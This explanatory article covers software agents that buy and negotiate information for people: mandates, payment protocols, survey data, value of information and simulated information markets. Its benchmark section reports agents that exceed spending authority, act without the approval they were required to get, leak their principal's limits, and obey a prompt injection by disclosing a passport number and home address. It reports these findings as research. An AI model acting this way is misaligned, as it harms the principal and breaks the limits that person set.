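# Software agents that buy, sell and negotiate information for people: delegation, trust and safety

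## Why people would send software to trade in information

Software agents that trade in information find, value, bargain for and pay for reports, datasets, answers and similar goods on someone's behalf. People have long used brokers and dealers for this kind of work. Sending a program became practical only in the last few years, once programs could read offers in ordinary language and engineers had built ways to make payments as small as a cent over the internet. The subject is part computer science and part economics, which has studied delegation and the trade in knowledge for decades.

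Suppose a person is thinking of buying a used car. The purchase will leave them 2,000 euros better off if the car is sound and 3,000 euros worse off if it has a hidden defect, which has a probability of 0.3. They have a program that can buy an inspection report on the car for 100 euros.

That program is a *software agent* because it acts for someone and chooses some of its own steps. (A standing order at a bank also spends its owner's money, but it chooses nothing.) The person the agent acts for is its *principal*. The *counterparty* is the other party to a deal. Here it is the seller of the report, who might be a mechanic, a firm or another program working for one of them. The *agent provider* is the company that builds or runs the agent. The report is an *information good*, something a buyer values for what they can learn from it. A market in which agents and people trade such goods is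 an *information economy*.

Someone who wants a single report at 100 euros might buy it themselves, but the case for software improves as purchases get smaller and more numerous. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes an agent instructed to find a reliable hatchback for under £9,000. After reading the free listing, the agent pays the seller £0.25 for a digest of the service history, then £1.50 for a fuller pack with diagnostic codes and brake measurements. It pays other firms small fees to check whether the car is stolen, written off or still carrying a loan. It puts about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car passes all these checks. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, the same agent would spend only a few pence on checks. The prices are invented and the market is a proposal, but the example shows that a program can make small decisions for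 forty cars at once, when hardly anyone would spend ten minutes working out whether one digest is worth 25 pence.

### An awkward thing to buy

Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. An inspector has to examine a car to write the first report, but every further copy is practically free. Vidal and Durfee, in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, concluded that in such a market "it is useless to talk about supply and demand", since the supply of any existing item has no real limit. That goes a bit too far, because somebody still has to pay for the first copy. But the unlimited supply does explain why a seller of information can't make a living by selling the same thing as everyone else, and has to fit the product to the customer.

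The other difficulty is that buyers can't be sure of quality before they pay. In Vidal and Durfee's model market, a buyer announces what it wants, the sellers each name a price, and the buyer picks one and pays before receiving the good. Nothing obliges the seller to provide good quality. Even afterwards, buyers may disagree about the quality of what they received. Of two people who pay for the same web search, one may care about speed and the other about relevance. Letting buyers inspect the information first doesn't work well either, because a buyer who has read a report no longer needs to buy it.

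In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how bad this can get. Suppose buyers would pay 10,000 euros for a sound car and 5,000 for a defective one, while owners would sell a sound car for 8,000 and a defective one for 4,000. Half the cars on sale are defective, and only the owners know which. Buyers who can't tell will offer at most the average, 7,500. That is too little for the owners of sound cars, so they withdraw. Once buyers realise that only defective cars remain, they cut their offers to 5,000 or less. The sound cars go unsold, even though some buyers value them more than their owners do. If only one car in five were defective, though, the average would be 9,000 and the owners of sound cars would stay.

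A person who orders an inspection report to avoid buying a bad car may face Akerlof's problem again when buying the report. An inspector can fabricate a report in a minute instead of spending hours on a careful inspection. If buyers can't tell the difference, both kinds of report sell for the same price, and careful inspectors lose money.

### The agent and its provider

Delegation adds a problem unrelated to sellers, because someone who acts for another person usually has interests of their own and knows better than that person how hard they tried. A house broker may press a client to take a quick, low offer because the extra commission on a better one isn't worth another month's work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The standard remedies rely on the representative's own interests, by offering a share of the gain or a bonus, or by threatening dismissal.

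A software agent has no wage to bargain over and doesn't get bored in the third hour of comparing service histories, though a bonus won't make it try harder either. But its provider has interests of its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Meta gives its Muse agents away and hopes to cover the cost of running them from fees on the checkouts they complete. Meta would earn such a fee when the agent buys a car, but not when it advises its principal against buying one. This isn't evidence that Muse pushes people to buy, but a principal would want to know about it.

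Retailers also have an interest in which agents shoppers use. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Walmart lets shoppers pick its goods inside Google's Gemini, but its own agent, Sparky, then takes over the basket. A person can therefore begin a purchase with one company's agent and finish it with the seller's.

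### From a digital library to language models

The idea predates the technology that made it workable. In the late 1990s, Vidal and Durfee worked on the University of Michigan Digital Library, a project to run a library as a collection of agents that each had one speciality and traded services with one another for profit. Outsiders could add their own agents, so the designers treated every agent as purely selfish.

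In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, from IBM's Information Economies group, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) expected the internet and the world economy to merge within a decade into a single market with "billions of autonomous software agents". They began with the time it takes to compare prices. Driving to two or three bookshops for the cheapest copy of a Harry Potter novel takes an hour or two. Checking three online shops took them about five minutes and saved one cent. A price-comparison program listed roughly fifty offers within 20 seconds, and the cheapest was half a dollar lower. They reasoned that agents would next trade with each other, for example buying a hundred search results in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve the price. They also warned that such markets might not behave like human ones, and their simulations produced price wars.

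The decade passed without the billions, probably in part because the early agents needed highly structured markets. Vidal and Durfee's agents traded a single good with a fixed list of prices and qualities, and each buyer was given a function that set the value of each quality. Real offers come as prose. Kephart and colleagues remarked that banner advertising could not support services for agents "unless they learn to read ads", and they saw no reason why anyone would teach them. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can read advertisements well.

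*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) illustrates what such a model can take on. Twelve configurations of language models used digital dollars to buy data from simulated sellers whose prices and deliveries varied. One task was to calculate the combined market value of two companies from closing prices and share counts. The client set a budget and required an expense report. The agent chose the seller and decided which checks to make: whether the quote matched the listed price, whether it had expired, what earlier purchases had delivered, and whether the delivery fitted the request.

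Agents also needed a way to make small payments. Stripe, a large payment processor, charges 2.9% plus 30 cents for a standard online card payment in the United States, a rate that *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites to explain why cards don't suit agents. On a one-cent purchase, the fee would be thirty times the price. A payment protocol called x402 avoids the card networks and lets an agent pay without anyone having to click anything. The agent requests a file or an answer, and the seller's server responds with a price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then signs an authorisation to pay in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the network's fee.

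### How much agents really buy

Since the ledger is public, anyone can count the payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026. They then traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went. In 21% of the payments, a wallet provably paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% moved inside clusters of wallets with linked funding. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.

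The remaining 15% of payments reached someone outside a known cluster, but even those may not be real purchases. Ling and colleagues could only place the value of genuine trade between $188,000, the amount shown to have reached sellers in the public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove fictitious. The range is too wide to give a size for the market, but it rules out the headline figure, which is more than twice the upper bound. Faking activity is cheap because the facilitators pay the network fees, and reproducing the entire count of payments would cost about $356,000. There were also few sellers. The more than 25,000 services advertised on Base had only 811 distinct recipients of money, of which 249 had ever earned ten dollars.

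In a newer count, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 66.1 million payments on 16 blockchains from late March to late August 2026. The median payment was one cent, and the total was $6.1 million, or about $39,000 a day. The count excludes wallets that paid themselves, but that filter alone does not catch one operator moving money among several wallets, so the total is probably still too high. Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days to 21 June, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, though a "buyer" here is a wallet, and opening a new one is easy.

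Agents also account for little of ordinary shopping so far. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times figures cited by Landymore. Over the same days a year earlier, it processed $40 billion in total, two thousand times as much. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported a 91% rise in AI traffic to retail sites, but this measures visits rather than purchases. People ask an assistant what to buy and then mostly buy it themselves. PYMNTS counted about 61 million Americans who start their shopping research with AI, but about 60% of the latest AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, pointed out that the technology was three months old, so the figures can't show that agent purchases will stay small.

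### What people would hand over

About one in ten people would let software buy things without their approval. In a survey of 322 American consumers in January 2026, Gartner (2026) found that willingness to let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for things like household supplies. The consultancy Accenture published much more positive results, in which 74% said they trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. But *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) notes that only one in ten trusted agents to complete a transaction without approval. Willingness varies widely with age. In American figures cited by Practical Ecommerce, the pollster Ipsos found 27% among people born from 1997 to 2012 and 4% among those born between 1946 and 1980.

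Better models don't seem to have made many more people willing to let AI buy things for them. Ipsos' *AI can shop for you. But will consumers let it?* reports that 26% of Canadians would let AI make the final purchase decision in July 2026, essentially the same share as in December 2024. If people were mainly worried that the software wasn't clever enough, the share would probably have risen over those nineteen months.

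Much of the reluctance is about payment. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, in which 68% used an agent every week but half disliked letting one use their card, even for a purchase they had requested. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 63% of 1,000 Australian shoppers were interested in trying a shopping agent, while 4% wanted AI help when paying. Visa (2026) found that 56% of respondents would let an agent search and compare, fewer than four in ten would give it their saved payment details, and most would let it buy "if the right guardrails are in place". Companies that sell payment services or fraud protection have a reason to report that people want safeguards, but Gartner sells neither and its figures are no more encouraging.

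The most useful result for trade in information is from a survey by Signicat, a Norwegian digital-identity company, because it asked about small and large purchases separately. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 19% of respondents would trust AI with a low-value purchase and 8% with a high-value one. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳*, the survey covered 4,050 adults in nine European countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year. When Signicat asked what would make them more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose keeping the final approval and 32% chose being able to override the AI at any point.

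None of these questions was about buying information, which people may find easier to delegate. The inspection report costs 100 euros, and after the agent buys the report, the person still decides whether to buy the car. Someone who would never let a program buy a car might be content to let it buy the report, as long as it can't spend more than that or promise anything else.

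## Setting the agent's mandate

An agent's *mandate* is what the principal authorises it to do, spend, reveal and promise, and until when. The instruction "find out whether this car is any good" doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, whom it may buy from, or whether it may give a mechanic the principal's home address. Whether a deal made under the mandate legally binds the principal is a separate question.

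Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gives an example in which a man called Ethan sends an agent to negotiate a hospital bill of $5,450. The agent may settle for $2,650 or less without checking with him. It must ask about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and it may never go above $3,600. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs, and it may not mention his inheritance. The $3,600 is Ethan's *reservation price*, the most a buyer would pay. (For a seller, it is the least they would accept.)

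Ethan's mandate has no end date and no way to withdraw it. A fuller one, for the used car, might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Buy an inspection report on the grey hatchback in the attached advertisement, so that I can decide whether to buy the car. |
| Spending limit | You may pay up to 100 euros without asking. Never pay more than 150. |
| Counterparties | Registered garages and inspection firms within 30 km, except any that the car's owner recommends. |
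| Disclosure | You may give them the registration number and the car's location. Do not give them my name or address, or tell anyone what I would pay for the report or the car. |
| Promises | You may promise to pay on delivery. Do not agree to a subscription, and do not promise anyone that I will buy the car. |
| When to ask | Ask before paying between 100 and 150 euros. If I don't answer, don't buy. |
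| Expiry | Your authority ends on Friday at 18:00. |
| Revocation | If I send "stop", make no new commitments, cancel what you can, and list for me what you can't. |

An expiry date ends the agent's authority even if the principal has forgotten about the agent, while a "stop" instruction only helps if it arrives before the payment goes out. Instructions about bargaining style would probably add little, since they had little effect in Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with agents that traded for its employees.

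An agent could follow every line of this mandate and still buy the wrong report. Suppose a garage inspected the car eight months ago and sells copies of its report for 20 euros. The report covers the right car, comes from a registered garage and is cheap, but the principal wanted to know the car's current condition.

The spending limit is also ambiguous, because the 100 euros could apply to each payment or to the total. Suppose another garage charges 90 euros to inspect the engine and brakes and 45 to inspect the electronics, as two purchases. The agent can buy both without asking if the limit applies to each payment, but it has to ask if the limit applies to the total, which is 135 euros.

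The principal can fix both by requiring an inspection carried out this week and adding "in total" to the limit. There will be other gaps. An instruction to ask whenever the mandate has two readings would catch only the gaps the agent notices, so an agent that never considers the date of the report would not ask about it.

### How often the agent should ask

The principal could approve every deal, approve only those above some price, or leave everything to the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases in a month, 90 at 1 euro and 10 at 100 euros. One in ten purchases in each group is a mistake that wastes the whole price. The principal spends two minutes checking a proposal, values that time at 60 cents, and catches 80% of the mistakes in the proposals they check.

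| The principal approves | Time spent | Cost of that time | Lost to mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every deal | 200 minutes | €60.00 | €21.80 | €81.80 |
| deals above €10 | 20 minutes | €6.00 | €29.00 | €35.00 |
| nothing | none | €0.00 | €109.00 | €109.00 |

The threshold is clearly the best option here because nearly all the money at risk is in ten purchases. On these figures, a check is worth its cost when the price is above 7.50 euros, since 7.50 × 0.1 × 0.8 is 60 cents. The 80% catch rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because someone who gets a hundred requests a month may start approving them unread. If they catch only 40% of the mistakes, asking them to approve every deal costs 125.40 euros, which is more than the cost of having no checks.

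A threshold in euros doesn't protect against losses unrelated to price. A one-cent purchase can reveal a home address, so Ethan has a separate rule for his pay stubs. Sellers may also learn the threshold and price just below it. The models Liu tested revealed their threshold to the other side in up to 20% of negotiations, depending on the model, and the other side exploited it.

### An agent that can't concede

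A limit can also be a bargaining tool. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by sending a representative who is known to be unwilling to give way. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. One of Schelling's examples was using thugs to collect extortion money, because people believe their threats.

Suppose a garage would inspect the car for anything above 60 euros, and the principal would pay up to 150. If the two sides split the difference, the price is 105. If the principal instead authorizes the agent to spend only 80 and then boards a long flight, the garage can take 80 or lose the job, so it takes 80. But the limit also risks losing the deal. If the garage's minimum were 90, there would be no inspection, although both sides would have been happy with a price of 120.

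All of this depends on the garage believing the limit. Any buyer can claim to have no authority above 80 euros, so a garage that can't check has no reason to believe it. An ask-me-first rule also undermines the limit, because the garage only has to hold out until the agent asks for permission to go higher. A signed document shows that the principal authorised 80 euros, but they could sign another for 150 ten minutes later. The garage would need to know that no higher authority exists and that none will arrive in time.

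Announcing a limit also weakens the buyer's position, since a garage that would have taken 65 euros now knows it can get 80. It makes sense to announce a limit only if it is binding and well below the real reservation price, because announcing the real one gives the other side the whole gain.

### Mandates that others can check

Like the garage, the shop and the bank want to check an agent's mandate. They can take a person's click on "buy" as consent, but when an agent sends the order, they need some other evidence that a person authorised it.

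Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a mode in which the principal approves the final purchase and another in which they approve only limits and then leave. In the second mode, the purchase of an inspection report would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the acceptable items, merchants, amounts and dates.
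2. A "trusted surface" shows the draft to the principal and obtains their consent, for example with a fingerprint. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. It then has the mandate signed cryptographically, so that any later change would show. The mandate names the agent's own key, which stops anyone else from using it.
3. The agent finds a garage, and the garage signs an offer that lists the goods and the price.
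4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate tied to that exact offer.
5. The garage checks the items and merchant against the open mandate. The credential provider, such as the company that runs the principal's digital wallet, checks the payment limits before it releases the means of payment.
6. The garage and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for at most $200 and expires after an hour. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

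Writing limits in machine-readable form closes one of the gaps in the car mandate, because AP2 has separate fields for the maximum per payment and the total budget. But it can also introduce new problems. The documentation defines the maximum per payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who copies that example could set a limit that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

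If all the signatures are valid, they show which limits someone approved, which offer the agent accepted and that the offer fell within the limits, but not that the limits matched what the principal wanted. The agent drafts the mandate from its own understanding of the task, a step AP2 doesn't cover, so a principal who approves the draft without reading it also approves any misunderstanding it contains. In one variant, the signing key belongs to the agent provider, so the signature proves only that the provider vouches for the principal's consent.

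The checks do not cover quality either. AP2 matches items by an identifier, like a product number, so the eight-month-old report would pass if its identifier were on the list. The standard limits also do not cover what the agent may reveal or promise in conversation. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it, which is much easier to write for "before Friday" than for "a careful inspection".

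AP2 wouldn't do much for Schelling's tactic either. The payment limit goes to the credential provider, the card network and the garage's payment processor, while the garage gets only the limits on items and merchants. That helps keep the reservation price private, but AP2 allows one company to fill several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could see the limit.

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has published the specification for anyone to use. The project's description, *Verifiable Intent*, separates an immediate mode ("Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99") from an autonomous one ("Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse"). Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, says both AP2 and Verifiable Intent are now with the Alliance for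 standardisation. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is narrower. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it lets a seller's server confirm that a request comes from a genuine agent but doesn't carry the terms the principal authorised. In September 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their protocols work together.

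None of this quite solves the problem of limits that run over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. Its first three purchases may be within the budget and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep a running total. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record that sellers, banks and networks could consult before, during and after a payment. The draft was open for comment until the end of that month and is a basis for future specifications, so nobody can rely on it yet.

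### Do agents keep to their mandates?

Payment checks cover only the payment, and an agent can do plenty of damage before then. Liu built SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure this. Its 1,764 scenarios pair each of 252 situations, such as refunds, rents, salaries and second-hand sales, with seven tactics. In 13 of the 18 types of situation, the other side is an institution, such as an insurer or a hospital billing department. A fixed program decides the other side's offers, so every model faces the same opponent. The principal is also simulated, and answers when the agent asks for approval. An agent achieves a *faithful success* if it reaches a deal within the mandate, or walks away if none is possible, without ever exceeding its authority or revealing a protected fact or the principal's limit.

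Seventeen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, achieved this in 6% to 75% of the test scenarios. A simple rule-based program achieved it in 92%, though its author knew how the scenarios were built. Forty-eight percent of the deals the models made involved at least one breach.

Most models were better at obeying the limit than at keeping it secret. They agreed to terms beyond the limit in 1 to 26% of negotiations, and told the other side what the limit was in 2 to 80%. In one case, a company had offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree "at or above $145". They settled on $145. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the rule-based program's messages and changed nothing else. The program's average share of the possible gain fell from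 70% to zero. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit, while language models often don't.

In 2 to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents also accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval. When the principal tightened the limit midway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements reached afterward met the old limit but not the new one.

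Some kinds of pressure worked much better than others. Invented legal caps and false deadlines made almost no difference. Stonewalling, in which an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final and that nobody more senior could help, lowered faithful success by 9 percentage points. The agents asked for a supervisor in only 56% of those cases. The largest drop, 12 points, came from *prompt injection*, text planted in what an agent reads to make it act against its instructions. One agent answered a fake compliance check with its principal's passport number and home address.

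Liu also tried two remedies on Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the middle of the ranking. Ordinary code that blocked unauthorised commitments cut agreements beyond the limit from 4% of negotiations to none, and other breaches of authority from 12% to 2%. But the agent still revealed confidential facts in more than half of its negotiations, because the code didn't read its messages. A long prompt about secrecy reduced leaks from 54% of negotiations to 35%, but it also reduced deals from 59% to 26%. Neither remedy raised faithful success by a clear margin.

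These were fairly small models that answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better. Even so, spending rules are better written in code than in the prompt, because code can enforce them whichever model is used. Disclosure rules still depend mostly on the model.

### What an agent reveals by how it shops

An agent may reveal its principal's reservation price without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent, and another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Half of the buyer agents got a confidential budget, one of six amounts between $50 and $500. The other half got only a description of a person, ranging from a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" to an audiophile with an expensive stereo.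 The researchers had assigned each description one of the same six amounts. They ran 60 conversations for each amount in each group, 720 in total.

The descriptions leaked far more than the budgets. For each extra dollar assigned, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the agent had a description and by 21 cents when it had a secret budget. Estimates averaged $510 for the audiophile's agent, close to the assigned $500, and $222 for agents with a secret budget of $500. Alavi and Nozari call the cause *role coherence*, meaning that an agent that represents a student shops like a student. It hesitates over a $40 difference that the audiophile's agent wouldn't mention. When another model removed every reference to the buyer's job, habits and possessions from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per assigned dollar.

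Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction in a prompt can close this leak, and they propose changes such as an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request. Their experiment doesn't quite support that strong a claim. The agents with a budget were told to keep it secret, but the agents with a description weren't told to hide anything, so the experiment didn't test how well they would have followed such an instruction. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, which may have made the buyers easier to read. The "true" amounts were also the researchers' guesses about what such people would pay, and three descriptions written for the $300 level produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

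Even so, the result is a reason to tell an agent no more about its principal than the task requires. That is easy for the inspection report, because the garage needs to know about the car and the agent needs only a price limit. It is harder when the agent must choose among forty cars, since it can't choose well without knowing who will drive the car and what they care about.

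## Deciding what information is worth before buying it

The mandate lets the agent pay 100 euros for an inspection report, but the agent still has to work out whether a given report is worth that much. The *value of information* is how much better a buyer can expect a decision to turn out with the information than without it.

The used car has a 0.3 chance of a hidden defect, which would turn a gain of 2,000 euros into a loss of 3,000. Buying it without a report is therefore worth 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = 500 euros on average. With a perfectly reliable report, the principal would buy the car only if it was sound, and the decision would be worth 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 euros on average. The report is worth the difference, 900 euros, which is the most the principal should pay for it. They should pay much less if a nearby garage charges 100 euros for the same information.

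Even an honest inspector makes mistakes, and mistakes lower the value of the report:

| Report | Value of the decision | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | |
| Finds every defect, no false alarms | €1,400 | €900 |
| Finds 80% of defects, wrongly fails 10% of sound cars | €1,080 | €580 |
| Finds 20% of defects, wrongly fails 10% of sound cars | €540 | €40 |

The last report isn't worth 100 euros, even though that is a small sum compared with the price of a car. The chance that the inspector is dishonest would lower all these values further.

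The agent also has to estimate the probability of a defect, but a rough estimate is often enough. A perfect report is worth more than 100 euros at any probability between about 3% and 95%. Outside that range, the principal can already be fairly sure whether to buy the car. The report's value peaks at 1,200 euros when the probability is 40%, because buying the car and not buying it are then equally good.

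Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing to this buyer, so a second perfect report would be a waste of money. But a cheap check can be worth buying just to avoid an expensive one. Suppose a 5-euro registry search has a one-in-ten chance of showing that an insurer once wrote the car off. If it does, the agent can skip the 100-euro inspection, so the search saves an average of 10 euros in inspection fees. Ventirozos and Shardlow imagine an agent that buys its cheapest evidence first for this reason, and stops once the next piece is worth less than its price.

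### How well agents judge what to buy

Language models have done badly in recent tests of when to pay for more evidence. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a list of priced tools, including a local search for 18 units and a deep-research tool for 260. In 115 of the tasks, agents could reach the answer only with deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 rarely used it, doing so once with a budget of 370 and three times with a budget of 644. In another 72 tasks, a cheap search was enough, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still used deep research in 1.4% of them with a budget of 90 and in 19.4% with a budget of 480.

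*When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two small models, which paid up to 4 units for each passage of text. On medical exam questions with a budget of 20 units, Qwen3-8B spent 5.1 on average and answered 68% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B spent 18.4 and answered 60% correctly. When the budget rose to 30, Llama's spending rose to 27.0 and Qwen's stayed at about 5. With 100 questions, neither model's accuracy changed by more than chance could explain. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent given a generous limit will spend only what is useful.

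One remedy is to make the agent explicitly calculate what the information is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value of Information* for questions an agent might ask its own user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

The calculation has to estimate how much the information would help the principal, though. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a version that estimated how much a question would raise the agent's confidence in its best reading of the request. Among the questions it approved, these estimates had zero correlation with the value a separate judge assigned, probably because the method measured uncertainty instead of benefit. Finding out the colour of the car's seats removes some uncertainty, but it won't help a principal who only cares about the engine.

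Working out what information is worth also takes computation. One method in *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) had a model answer each question twice from memory and search only if the two answers disagreed. Skipping unnecessary searches saved 3,451 tokens (the units of text that models process) per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210 of them. The success rate also fell by 1.9 percentage points. For a digest that costs 25 pence, a fixed rule may well be better than a careful estimate.

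### The inspection paradox

In most of these tests, the agents paid for evidence before seeing it. A car buyer can look at the car before paying, but information is subject to the *inspection paradox*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962: buyers must see information to judge its worth, but once they have seen it, they have no need to pay.

Sellers usually respond by showing a title, a summary or a sample. They can also ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement, but then they have to find out whether the buyer used the information anyway and prove it in court. The forum post *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* says the problem arises because buyers can't commit to forgetting what they've seen. It mentions an imaginary solution in which the buyer decides whether to buy while on a drug that blocks long-term memory. A person can't do this, but a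 program can delete what it has read.

### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market on this idea and called it the Information Bazaar. A purchase works like this:

1. The buyer's agent posts a *tender* on a public board. It consists of a question and the most the agent may spend.
2. The sellers' agents search their documents and reply with a limited number of *quotes*. Each quote contains a price and the full text of the passage for sale.
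3. The buyer's agent removes duplicates, and a ranking program picks the three most relevant passages from up to fifty. A language model reads them alongside their prices and decides which to buy, if any.
4. The sellers of the chosen passages receive their money. The agent's memory of all the other passages is erased at once.
5. The agent drafts an answer from what it bought. If something is missing, it posts follow-up questions as new tenders, and the answers can lead to further questions. It stops when it has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a set depth. It then works the later answers back into the first one.

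The researchers stocked the market with passages from 725 papers about language models. They had a model write questions that particular passages would answer, and kept the best 110. Because each question was written from a known passage, called its *gold passage*, they knew which purchase was the right one. Prices depended on how often other papers had cited the first author. A passage cost about $10 of play money on average and up to $100.

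The first experiments tested whether models would make irrational purchases. Each model was offered two rewordings of the same passage, so it had no reason to buy both, or to choose the more expensive one when the prices differed. GPT-4 did best. Llama 2 rarely bought both at equal prices but made more mistakes when the prices differed.

GPT-3.5 chose sensibly at equal prices only with *debate prompting*. In this method, the model writes an argument before it decides, between Bobby, who wants the best possible answer, and Michael, who doesn't want to waste money. The debate also prevented most of GPT-3.5's mistakes at unequal prices and some of Llama 2's.

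A dishonest seller could exploit other quirks in how the models buy. Llama 2 tended to buy the last passage, and GPT-3.5 tended to avoid the first. Llama 2 also avoided gold passages with very low prices, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

To test inspection, the researchers showed the models either the full passages or only the titles of the papers and sections. With the full text, Llama 2 bought only the gold passage 18% more often, GPT-4 17% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often. They then ran the whole market with Llama 2 agents and budgets from $10 to $200, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers. Agents that could inspect passages gave better answers for the same money, especially when they spent more. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once agents spent more than about $50. In a sample of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about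 as often as the judges agreed with each other.

The whole-market result probably overstates the benefit of inspection. Agents that saw only titles also lacked the ranking program, so some of the difference may come from better filtering. The market was also easy because every question had a passage that answered it and nobody had written a passage to fool a buying agent.

These were 2023 models, and current ones would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes. Newer tests of inspection are hard to find. Ventirozos and Shardlow reviewed existing benchmarks in June 2026 and found none that treated information as a good to buy with small payments. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) simulates a market in which buyers choose from descriptions of the 20 closest matches, because reviewing all the data would be impractical.

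### When a true claim misleads

An agent that reads a report before paying can see what is in it, but not what the seller left out. Suppose the agent estimates that the car's gearbox has a 0.1 probability of failing within a year. A seller offers a note saying, truthfully, that the manufacturer has recalled this type of gearbox, and the agent raises its estimate to 0.4. But the seller also knows that a garage has already replaced the faulty part in this car. If the agent knew both facts, its estimate would be 0.2.

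Suppose the principal could buy a warranty for 300 euros that would cover a repair bill of 1,000. At a probability of 0.1, the warranty is worth 100 euros, so the principal should decline it. The recall note alone raises the probability to 0.4 and the warranty's value to 400 euros. The note therefore seems to improve the decision by 100 euros, and the agent would pay up to that much for it. With both facts, the probability is 0.2 and the warranty is worth only 200 euros, so the principal should still decline it and the agent would pay nothing for the two facts together. The seller can charge for the recall note only by keeping quiet about the repair. The principal then pays for the note and overpays for the warranty by 100 euros, even though the agent read the whole note and everything in it was true.

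The three probabilities come from an abstract example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. Their buyer forecasts an event and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. They state the seller's gain as log 4 for the one-sided claim and log 2 for the full context, but those figures hold only if the event occurs. Averaged over both outcomes, as their definition of value requires, the gains are 0.31 and 0.04. The one-sided claim still earns more, so the seller has a reason to leave out the context.

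### Buying information about information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, lets the agent consult the market again before it decides on an offer. While one language model evaluates the recall note, another requests information from sellers that would help judge it. A seller might offer the repair record for a small fee. Another model could then request information about the repair record, and so on down to a fixed depth. The agent decides on the deepest offers first and works back up to the original decision.

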